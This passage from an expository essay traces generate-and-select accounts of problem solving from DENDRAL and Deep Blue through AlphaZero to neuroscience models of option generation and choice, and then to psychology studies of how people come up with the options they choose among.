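Edward Feigenbaum, who had taken Simon's classes, came to think that researchers were paying too much attention to search and too little to knowledge. His main evidence was DENDRAL, a program he began in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others. It worked out a molecule's structure using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. Twenty carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319 structures, and larger molecules have many more. DENDRAL used rules from chemists to exclude whole families of structures before generating any. It then predicted what the instrument would show for each remaining candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the data.

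DENDRAL was therefore a generate-and-test program, and Newell and Simon listed it among the few that performed at a professional level. Feigenbaum argued in the 1970s that its power came mainly from the chemical knowledge built into it and hardly at all from its general reasoning method. His argument supports the weak form of the claim but counts against the strong form. Acquiring that knowledge was also slow and expensive, because someone had to get it from experts and write it down rule by rule.

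The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that much of what experts know couldn't be expressed as rules. In the 1960s he examined a transcript that Simon had used, in which a chess player thinks aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that programs could do it. But he asked how the player had noticed the rook, since the transcript contains no sign that the player checked each piece in turn.

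One answer is that the player counted out the alternatives unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if this unconscious process was fast and accurate, it should have continued until the best move came to mind, and the player would have had no reason to switch to slow, conscious calculation. If it was inaccurate, switching to a conscious version of the same process would hardly help. He concluded that people "zero in" on what matters in a different way, through a dim awareness of the whole board that makes one part of it look promising or dangerous. In his view, programs lacked this ability, which was why they got stuck at chess despite doing well at checkers.

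Seymour Papert, a mathematician at M.I.T., replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do something because Dreyfus couldn't imagine how one could. This was a fair criticism of Dreyfus's claims about machines. He had given good reasons to think that chess players do something besides counting out, but he hadn't shown that a program couldn't do it as well. Mac Hack, a chess program from M.I.T., beat Dreyfus in 1967.

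Newell and Simon had a more constructive answer by the time of their lecture. Research suggested that chess masters had stored about 50,000 patterns of pieces, each with moves that tend to suit it. On this theory, the player notices the undefended rook because he recognises a familiar pattern, and recognition replaces search. But Newell and Simon had little experience of systems with so much stored knowledge, and nobody knew how to get all those patterns into a computer.

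### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It won largely by searching huge numbers of positions, a method Newell and Simon had thought unpromising. Its special chips examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, and in three minutes it typically looked about 12 half-moves ahead, and much further along forcing lines. Its designers, with help from grandmasters, also gave it a great deal of human chess knowledge. They built an evaluation function that scored positions by some 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file, and did most of the tuning by hand.

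Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the best human at chess without focusing on a few promising moves as people do. The same method failed at Go, in which two players place stones on a large grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and it is very hard to write down what makes a position good, which strong players describe by saying that a shape looks right. In the early 2000s, the best Go programs still lost to ordinary club players.

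AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, learned from data how to judge positions. It used a policy network to propose moves and a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. The policy network was first trained on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. It then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against earlier versions of itself. Even without search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulated games for each move. With search, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

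Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human games. They started from the rules, with a single network that gives each legal move a prior (the probability that it is the right one to play) and the position a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. To choose a move, the program repeatedly follows a path from the current position through the tree of possible moves. At each position along the path it takes the move with the highest score, where

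score = Q + c × P × √(total visits to the position) ÷ (1 + N)

Here P is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions it has led to. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update Q for every move on the path. After several hundred or many thousand passes, the program plays the move with the most visits.

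The example below has c = 1 and 100 visits so far, so the square root is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The program tries C next because it has tried C only once, even though C has the lowest prior and the lowest value. If the second attempt also gives 0.20, C's score falls to about 0.54 and the search returns to A. If it gives a much higher value, C will get more visits. But if an untried move had a prior of one in a thousand and a starting value of 0, and A kept its value of 0.50, the search would need about 250,000 visits before it tried that move even once. The generator doesn't exclude any move, but in practice it determines which moves the selector considers.

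The search also trains the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, with 800 passes of search before each move. Training moved the network's priors closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the final results. The improved network then made later searches better. Because AlphaZero uses selection in training as well as in play, its generator is not fixed.

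After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much less computation AlphaZero used, because its network did far more arithmetic for each position and ran on special chips. Still, they show how many positions a program can ignore once it has learned which ones to examine. This is very like zeroing in, and AlphaZero did it without a chess expert writing down the patterns.

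DeepMind used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, to measure how much search still contributed to AlphaGo Zero's play. The full program was rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing the move with the highest prior, was rated 3,055, close to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. By the rating formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000, which is strong evidence that selection matters even with an excellent generator. But the search would have been little use on its own, since the same search procedure played terribly at the start of training, when the network's weights were random.

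### Chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead

In 2024 Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far a network could replace search in chess. They had the chess program Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in each position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these evaluations. The largest, with 270 million weights, played without examining any lines of play and reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess.

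The system still selected among candidates. The network estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and a short program played the move with the highest estimate. This is a generate-and-select loop one step deep. The generator only lists the legal moves, and the selector contains nearly all the chess knowledge. "Without search" means that neither the network nor the program examined the moves that could follow.

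The network's knowledge came from search, though, because Stockfish searched to produce the training examples. Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with AlphaZero in a tournament between programs. The Go and chess ratings in the table are on different scales.

| Program | Game | Rating without lookahead | Rating with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (400 passes per move) | Chess | 1,620 | 2,502 |
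| The 270-million-weight network | Chess | 2,299 | not applicable |

The new network was much stronger than AlphaZero's policy network alone, but weaker than AlphaZero with a modest search. On Lichess, its rating against other programs was only 2,299, far below its rating against people, perhaps because programs exploit tactical mistakes that people miss. In completely won positions, the network could rate several moves as certain to win and switch between them without ever finishing the game. For such positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves.

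Training and search can therefore replace each other to some extent. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in 2021 with small AlphaZero-style programs for the board game Hex, and found that ten times as much computing in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. Someone who will use a program millions of times may prefer to do the extra computing once, in training, and get good moves quickly afterwards.

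A network that plays well without an outer search might do something like searching internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in 2024 in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play and trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal activity. From the network's activity on the first position, the probe could predict the second move for its own side, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity linked to that later move also changed the network's choice of first move. So the network represents at least some future moves and uses them. This doesn't show that it compares several lines and rejects the bad ones, as a search program does.

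### The bitter lesson and the special advantages of games

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from this history that general methods that can use more computing power win in the long run. Researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying, but the general methods eventually overtook these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

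Sutton's lesson only partly contradicts Feigenbaum. AlphaZero depends on a vast amount of knowledge about chess, as Feigenbaum would have expected, but it acquired that knowledge by playing. Sutton objects to people writing the knowledge in. He also doesn't claim that search alone would be enough. Even Deep Blue, the successful program that came closest to relying on search alone, had thousands of hand-made features.

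The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People had designed vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this from scratch, and people had collected and labelled the pictures. Sutton could answer that these choices are much more general than rules about particular objects, and the success of ever larger networks has tended to support his view.

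Games, however, make search unusually easy. The rules specify every possible move and the position it leads to, so a program can explore millions of move sequences without error. Every game ends with an undisputed result, and a computer can quickly play another. By contrast, a doctor choosing a treatment can't be certain of its consequences, may take years to find out whether the choice was right, and can't try all the alternatives on the patient.

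DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero in 2019, worked without one of AlphaZero's advantages, access to the rules during the search. Instead, it learned its own model of what moves lead to and searched inside that model. It matched AlphaZero at chess and Go, and it also played 57 Atari video games, most of them very well. During training, though, it still needed an exact score and a simulator it could run millions of times.

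Even in Go, where the final result is exact, a program has to judge unfinished positions with a fallible network. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo used enough search to play better than any human. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones that the network wrongly judged to be safe. One member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, learned the strategy and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

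## Selection in the brain

Programmers built AlphaZero to propose moves and compare them. Nobody designed the brain, so researchers have to work out from its cells and connections whether one part proposes candidates and another chooses among them. Their three proposals are easy to confuse because all of them use the word "selection".

| Proposal | What the brain selects | What happens to the winners | Time for one round |
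|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Darwinism | Groups of connected neurons | Their connections grow stronger | Minutes to years |
| Darwinian neurodynamics | Patterns of activity | Other networks copy them, with errors | A fraction of a second to minutes |
| Selection by the basal ganglia | Possible actions, and perhaps thoughts | They control the muscles or the next thought | A fraction of a second |

### Neural Darwinism and Crick's objection

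The American biologist Gerald Edelman shared a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of antibodies, then turned to the brain. The immune system makes an enormous variety of antibodies before it meets a particular germ. The cells whose antibodies happen to fit that germ then multiply. In 1978 Edelman proposed that the brain also starts with a great variety of circuits and strengthens the useful ones.

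In *Neural Darwinism* (1993), Edelman starts from two observations. The fine wiring of the brain varies more between individuals than any engineer would accept in a machine, yet the animals behave normally. And a newborn animal doesn't find the world already divided into objects and events, so it needs some way to sort what it perceives.

Edelman's theory uses the variation to explain the sorting. As the brain develops, neurons multiply, migrate, connect and die in ways that genes control only loosely. This produces groups of hundreds or thousands of closely connected neurons, with many variants in each region. Experience then strengthens the connections in groups whose responses help the animal and weakens others, mostly without changing the anatomy. Groups in different areas also exchange signals continually, which he calls reentry. If one group responds to a ball's shape and another to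 its motion, the connections between them grow stronger, and the animal comes to perceive one moving ball.

Edelman's best evidence came from Charles Gray and Wolf Singer's experiments on cats. When a bar moved across a cat's field of view, neighbouring neurons in its visual cortex fired together, about 40 times a second. Two objects produced two separate rhythms. These results are good evidence that neurons act in groups, but they don't show that the brain selected those groups from a larger set of variants.

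Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later moved into neuroscience, attacked the theory in 1989. He called it "neural Edelmanism", according to the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist*. His best-known objection is that nothing in the theory replicates. Successful groups of neurons get stronger connections, rather than leaving offspring that inherit their traits as successful animals do. Crick was willing to speak of selection among synapses, the connections between neurons, but thought this would describe "almost all theories of neural nets". Edelman replied that his critics had misunderstood selection, which in the brain works by amplifying connections and doesn't need reproduction.

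Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "selection". The broader one comes from George Price, a population geneticist, whose equation of 1970 describes how the average of a trait z changes when some members of a population gain more weight than others:

(average w) × (change in average z) = cov(w, z) + average of (w × change in z)

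Here w is the factor by which each member's weight grows, and cov(w, z) measures how much w and z vary together. Suppose two groups of neurons with equal influence respond to a vertical line with strengths (z) of 0.2 and 0.8. Learning leaves the first group's influence unchanged (w = 1) and triples the second's (w = 3). The covariance is 0.3 and the average w is 2, so the average response rises by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. The last term is zero because neither group changed its own response. The equation applies even though nothing has reproduced, and Price thought it applied equally well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

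The narrower meaning comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who required units that multiply, pass on their traits and vary. Fire doesn't qualify because, although it multiplies, it inherits nothing from the match that lit it. Neuronal groups don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is about selection but isn't Darwinian.

The lack of copying in Edelman's theory weakens the analogy with Darwin more than the claim that thinking is generate-and-select, since best-of-N sampling doesn't copy its winners either. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* similarly defends Edelman by arguing that an organism needs only a repertoire of options to choose from. Crick's remark about neural nets is a stronger objection, because this use of "selection" is as broad as Dennett's and covers nearly all learning. Even if Edelman is right, his theory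 mainly explains how a person acquires a good generator, much as reinforcement learning shapes a language model before anyone asks it a question. It doesn't show that the person solves a problem by producing candidates and rejecting most of them.

### Darwinian neurodynamics

Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and their colleagues have proposed a mechanism for the missing replication. In their theory, Darwinian neurodynamics, patterns of neural activity multiply. If one network of neurons can learn to produce another's pattern, the pattern can spread through the brain without any neuron dividing.

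Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, built a computer model of this process from attractor networks. In such a network, every neuron is either on or off and connects to all the others. Once the network has learned a pattern, it can restore the whole pattern from a damaged version, rather as a person recognises a song from a few notes. New patterns gradually overwrite old ones. Occasionally the network settles into a mixture of several stored patterns, which gives the system a candidate it never learned. The model works in a cycle:

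1. Each network receives a noisy copy of a starting pattern.
2. It settles into an output pattern, which depends on what it has stored.
3. A working memory collects the outputs, and a scoring rule rates each one.
4. The system keeps the best pattern.
5. Some of the networks learn copies of that pattern, with a few random errors.
6. All the networks receive further noisy copies as their next starting pattern, and the cycle repeats.

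Step 5 allowed networks that began with only random patterns to reach a target that none of them had stored. Without it, the system could find only the best pattern that some network had already stored. The networks also retained earlier solutions. After the researchers alternated between two targets and then switched off learning, the system could still recall the right pattern each time the target changed.

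The hardest test used patterns of 100 on-or-off neurons, which allow 2^100 possibilities, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion. With 100 populations of ten networks each, the model found the single best pattern in about 10,000 generations. The task was easier than the number of possibilities suggests, because each pattern consisted of ten blocks of ten neurons and every block added to the score separately. Someone who knew where the blocks were could have found the best pattern by trying all 1,024 versions of each, or 10,240 trials in all. The model wasn't given the blocks' locations, and the problem contained many false peaks, but partial solutions still earned a higher score. In the simpler tests, the score was the proportion of neurons that matched the target, so the selector already contained the answer.

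Speed is another difficulty. Szilágyi and colleagues estimate that a cycle without learning would take between 160 and 310 milliseconds. They expect a few dozen generations a minute when the networks learn, because lasting changes to synapses take seconds to minutes. At 50 a minute, 10,000 generations would take over three hours.

A later model, described in *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2021), needed far fewer generations to solve a small problem. It had 100 networks arranged in a row, and those with better outputs trained their neighbours. The researchers gave it a travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 possible trips, and in the run they describe, the model found the shortest after 11 generations, after rating little more than a thousand outputs. Less strict selection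 weakened the search gradually, but once copying errors passed a certain level, the model suddenly lost the good solutions it had found. A brain that worked this way would therefore need fairly accurate copying.

Learning could also make the search less blind. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) describes calculations in which the connections in each circuit came to reflect which changes improved the score, so new variants tended to be better than random ones. Such a system could search faster than biological evolution, but its variations would no longer be blind in Campbell's sense, and its success would be partly due to the generator.

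The closest comparison with people uses a puzzle about a gardener who must plant four trees, each the same distance from all the others. The solution is to plant three in a triangle and the fourth on a hill in the middle, but most people think only of flat ground. In an earlier experiment, one of 31 people without preparation solved it within four minutes, compared with 16 of 28 who had received training and picture clues. Fedor, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem*, found that training and hints helped their model too, though these would presumably help many other kinds of problem-solver. When they varied the two separately, the model did best with a three-dimensional hint and no earlier three-dimensional training, although they had expected the combination to work best. Experimenters could look for this "beginner's luck"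 in people.

Nobody has yet observed the whole process in a brain. Experiments on mice support the existence of attractor networks, and most theories of memory assume that information passes from one brain area to another. Crucially, one circuit must copy another's pattern accurately enough for the copy to be copied again. De Vladar and Szathmáry treat this step as a black box and leave it to experimental neuroscience to verify, while Czégel and colleagues acknowledge that its neural basis is unknown. The simulations show that networks can search in this way if something in the brain copies and scores the patterns.

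### Choosing actions with the basal ganglia

Physiological evidence is much stronger for selection by the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. Their main input area, the striatum, receives signals from most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The signals then pass through other parts of the basal ganglia and the thalamus and return to the cortex, forming a loop. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally suppress actions. When the signal for one action becomes strong enough, the striatum lifts the suppression of that action. Even lampreys, jawless fish only distantly related to us, have separate loops for actions such as tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to a rock.

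Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases both disrupt this system. Parkinson's kills neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine, and patients have difficulty starting movements. Huntington's damages the striatum itself and causes movements that patients can't suppress. Dopamine also provides a plausible mechanism for Thorndike's law of effect. It helps the system learn, because many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse.

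This evidence mostly concerns actions. The parts of the cortex involved in planning have similar loops with the basal ganglia, so these loops may select thoughts too. Szilágyi and colleagues think they do, and assign the scoring in their model to these loops. They leave open whether the cortex or the striatum makes the final selection.

### Considering one option at a time

Recordings from rats give some evidence of the candidates themselves. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells together, researchers can tell which place their activity represents, even when the rat is somewhere else. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this as rats paused at a fork in a maze. The represented location moved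 ahead of the rat down one path, then down the other. It rarely moved back along the path the rat had just taken, which suggests that the rat was considering where to go rather than remembering where it had been.

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found a faster and more regular version of this. As rats ran through a maze, activity in the hippocampus alternated between two upcoming paths at eight cycles a second. The alternation became stronger near the fork but didn't appear to control the choice directly, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that, in another maze task, activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex predicted the rat's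 choice better than chance well before the fork. So a rat may already favour one path when its hippocampus represents both. The recordings are good evidence that the brain produces alternatives in turn, but they don't show where or how it picks one.

There is also evidence that the brain values options one at a time. In 2016 Erin Rich and Joni Wallis recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that is important for valuing things, while monkeys chose between two pictures. Groups of neurons alternated between representing the value of one option and the value of the other. The switches didn't follow the monkeys' gaze, so they probably reflected attention. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* likewise describes choice as a process in which the first option is the default and affects how the brain responds to the second. If attention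 determines which option the neurons are valuing, the same neurons can value anything, including things the animal has never encountered. But the brain then has to remember the value of the first option while it considers the second.

Other researchers think that different neurons handle different options. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* distinguishes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that represent the value of a particular offer, the value of the chosen offer, and which offer the animal chose. Electrical stimulation of the area changes choices, so activity there helps cause them. *Economic Choices under Simultaneous or Sequential Offers* found that the same groups of neurons were involved whether monkeys saw two juices together or one after the other. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* found that monkeys chose less accurately when the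 offers came in sequence, and tended to favour the second. This is hard to explain if the brain always values options in turn, but it may only mean that a monkey can look back at an offer that is still on the screen and has to remember one that isn't.

If valuation is serial, the brain can't search as game programs do. At eight new candidates a second, a rate nobody has shown the brain can reach, valuing a million would take about 35 hours. AlphaZero evaluates that many in about 17 seconds. A person who finds a good answer in a minute must therefore have a generator that produces few bad candidates, or a great deal of selection must happen in parallel before valuation begins. Szilágyi and colleagues need parallel selection for their evolutionary search, because they call purely serial evaluation "a killer" for it.

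### Byrnes's model of thinking

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has combined many of these findings into a model of how people think and decide. He presents it as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. The model divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and acquires nearly all its content from experience. The steering subsystem consists of mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

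Suppose a woman at her desk is wondering what to do next. Her thought generator, roughly the cortex, settles on one thought, such as fetching a slice of cake. What she perceives and knows limits the thoughts the generator can produce. She can imagine a cat on the desk, but she can't make herself see one that isn't there.

Thought assessors, which Byrnes places mainly in the striatum and related areas, then predict the consequences. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each has learned to predict one innate signal, such as the taste of something sweet, goosebumps or tears. One assessor predicts the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall.

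The steering subsystem makes the final decision based on these predictions and on hunger, pain and other information from the body, and it can override the predicted valence. Byrnes uses this to explain an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats eagerly approached the lever, though they had never liked the taste of that water. On his account, the learned valence was still bad, but another assessor predicted salt, and the steering subsystem responded to the body's need for it.

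If the verdict is good, the thought grows stronger and the woman gets up. If it is bad, the thought disappears and the generator produces another, perhaps about coffee. The verdicts also train both parts, so the assessors correct their predictions and the generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts that score well.

The candidates in this model come mostly one at a time. Byrnes allows that several possibilities compete while a thought is forming, as in the lamprey's loops. But he thinks a complete thought involves neurons across much of the cortex, and that two thoughts would need the same neurons in different states. An attractor network has the same limitation, because it can settle into only one of its stored patterns at a time. Byrnes suggests the process evolved from something like the behaviour of bacteria, which swim straight for longer when conditions improve and turn in a random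 direction sooner when conditions worsen.

Byrnes also appeals to introspection, noting that we often think of going to the gym and then of going to a café instead. This is weaker support, because Dennett's doubts about Poincaré's memory of his sleepless night apply to it too.

### How much of the design is innate?

The loop in Byrnes's model is simple, and the cortex may be fairly simple in design too. Its structure is similar throughout, and many neuroscientists think all of it uses much the same method to learn to see, speak or drive a car. Taken alone, this suggests that evolution had to produce only one good learning method and a lot of neurons.

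In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone accepts that the cortex is uniform but thinks evolution put much of the brain's complexity elsewhere. Since 2016 he has argued that the brain has many specific cost functions, the signals that set a learning system's goals. Squirrels and people learn with much the same kind of cortex, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because innate signals direct them to different things. Like Campbell's stand-in selectors, innate rewards for food, warmth, play, company and much else take the place of survival, which would come too late as a signal to teach the animal anything.

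Some of these signals have to respond to things that evolution could not have built into the brain. Marblestone's example is his shame at making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. In Byrnes's model, an assessor learns which thoughts in the cortex tend to come before an innate reaction, and so connects the new concept to the innate circuit.

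Marblestone finds support for Byrnes's theory in several animals. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the tutor's song or strays further from it, but these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. The bird and fly findings are better evidence than the mouse study because they involve signals in a known learning system. The variety of cells in the mouse could have other causes, since the hypothalamus and brainstem also control temperature, hormones and breathing. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

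These signals affect what a person becomes able to do, as well as what they want. A baby that finds faces and voices rewarding gets far more practice with language than one that ignores them, and a child that enjoys exploring learns more about how things work. One reply is that the signals explain what animals want but not how well they think, since a program with a proof checker doesn't need hunger or shame to find a proof. But if Marblestone and Byrnes are right, the brain's simple loop depends on an elaborate selector, and on a generator that this selector has been training since birth.

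The economist Robin Hanson suggests that the complexity lies in the stored tools instead. He compares the brain to a single-celled organism that makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment, so it can often cope with new conditions by combining them differently. Similarly, a general brain might contain a very large collection of specialised modules and a few simple ways to search for useful combinations. Some of that search would have happened during evolution, some would happen as a person learns, and some through culture, as people copy methods that worked for others.

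Hanson points out that people use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and that some people function well after losing half their brain. His toolbox would explain this, because a brain with spare tools could do most tasks in several ways. But a uniform cortex would explain the recovery equally well, since any healthy area could learn the lost skill. Mriganka Sur and colleagues came closer to separating the two ideas by rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, but their arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual area. So the auditory cortex could learn a job it had not evolved to do, though not quite as well as the area that normally does it.

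## How people come up with options and choose among them

Researchers supplied the options in the experiments on monkeys, as they do in most studies of human decisions, but in daily life people usually have to think of the options themselves. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) gives the example of someone who has missed a train and has to decide how to spend the time until the next one. The paper defines an option as a mental representation of an action that the person might decide on. The action need not be possible, so a tourist who considers visiting a museum without knowing it will be closed still has an option in mind.

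Before making a choice, people think of a few options, which psychologists call the consideration set. Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States to study how people form this set. In their theory, options come to mind largely because of their cached value, a rough average of past experience that takes almost no effort to look up. People then choose among those options by context-specific value, which depends on the present circumstances and takes more thought to work out.

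The two values usually agree, so the researchers needed a situation in which they differed. They asked participants to imagine having just had dental surgery and needing to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that required a lot of chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited that evening.

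Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, compared with 49% for suitability. When the researchers analysed both ratings together, general liking predicted what came to mind with a standardised slope of 0.47, compared with 0.16 for suitability. (The slope is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in the rating.) Suitability mattered more for the final choice, where general liking made no clear difference. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the middle for suitability and 3% below it.

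People usually came up with two to four options, and extra time added few more. In a pilot study with time limits from 5 to 25 seconds, people listed an average of 3.7 foods, and an extra 20 seconds added less than one more food.

In the dinner task, nobody knows which foods people failed to think of, so the researchers had to assume that the world contains about as many foods a person likes as dislikes. They avoided this problem in a task about the twelve months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, which the researchers had assigned at random. Then they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The points were irrelevant to this question, whose best answer is May, but months with more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. The effect was smaller than with food, but it appeared again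 in two repetitions. Once a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it.

In another experiment, the researchers asked some people which meal they would most want for dinner and others which they would least want. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. This is good evidence that people can't simply generate whatever kind of option a task requires. Liking something seems to bring it to mind even when the person needs something they dislike.

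### Why a few options can be enough

Morris and colleagues also simulated decisions with 1,000 possible actions to see when this arrangement is worthwhile. The agent had 1,025 units of time. It needed one unit to work out an action's value in the current context and 25 to carry out an action. An agent that evaluated all 1,000 actions would choose the best one but could act only once. An agent that acted purely from habit could act 41 times but would often choose badly.

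The best number of options to consider depended on how well an option's past value predicted its present value. It ranged from 2 to 12 for correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. When the correlation was perfect, relying on habit alone was best, because working out present values added no information.

The table gives approximate results for a correlation of 0.5. Values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the totals are in the same units.

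| Options considered each time | Actions that fit in the time | Total reward if past value supplies the options | Total reward if the options are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evaluation) | 41 | 66 | 0 |
| 5 | 34 | 84 | 40 |
| 12 | 28 | 75 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With five options, evaluating them raises the total from 66 to 84, while replacing the generator with a random one cuts it from 84 to 40. In this example, a good generator contributes more than selection does. But the simulation assumes that the agent can pick out the actions with the highest cached values instantly and without effort, and a large part of what needs explaining is how a brain could do that.

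Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, made a similar complaint about Kalis and colleagues. He agreed that the subject was important, but said they had defined option generation without explaining how people do it. Naming a process can create the illusion of understanding it. He wanted models explicit enough to run on a computer, and sketched one in which learned associations connect objects, actions and places in a network, and the mind produces options by following these connections, taking the more probable ones more often.

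### Retrieving options from memory

A model of this sort does well at predicting ordinary consumer choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, studied six categories of goods, including fast-food chains, fruit and running shoes. One group of people listed as many items in a category as they could remember, and the researchers used the lists to estimate a network of associations. A second group chose a favourite from a menu, which showed how much people liked each item. The researchers then predicted what a third group would choose without a menu, using the formula

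chance of choosing item i ∝ sum over all possible sets m of (chance of remembering m) × (chance of choosing i from m)

Suppose everyone prefers a small burger chain to McDonald's, but only 30% of people remember the small chain, while 90% remember McDonald's. If remembering one chain doesn't affect remembering the other, 30% choose the small chain, 63% choose McDonald's because they didn't think of the small chain, and 7% think of neither. With a menu, everyone would choose the small chain. The effect was smaller in the real data, where people chose McDonald's more often without a menu than with one.

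The model's predictions accounted for an average of 94% of the variation in how often people chose each item. It did better than models based on memory alone, models based on liking alone, and a rule that people choose the first thing they remember. This meets part of Kolodny's demand, since the model specifies how one memory leads to the next. It doesn't explain how people formed the associations between memories, because the researchers estimated those associations from what people listed.

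Zhang and colleagues also used brain scans, which indicated that choosing without a menu involves separate but interacting systems for memory and valuation. In 2012, Melissa Ellamil and colleagues had looked for a similar division in creative work by scanning art students as they designed book covers. Thinking of ideas particularly involved the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Judging the ideas involved areas linked to deliberate control and others active in daydreaming and emotion. The scans show that the brain can do the two jobs somewhat differently. But the researchers told the students when to produce ideas and when to judge them, so the study doesn't show that artists work in separate stages when left to themselves.

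### Sampling explanations and imagined games

People have to think of explanations as well as actions. In 2017 Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman modelled this as sampling. In their model, a person starts with one hypothesis, thinks of a variation on it, and moves to the new one more readily if it seems more probable. After enough steps, how often the person visited each hypothesis would reflect how probable it is. People stop after a few steps, so the hypothesis they start with influences the result.

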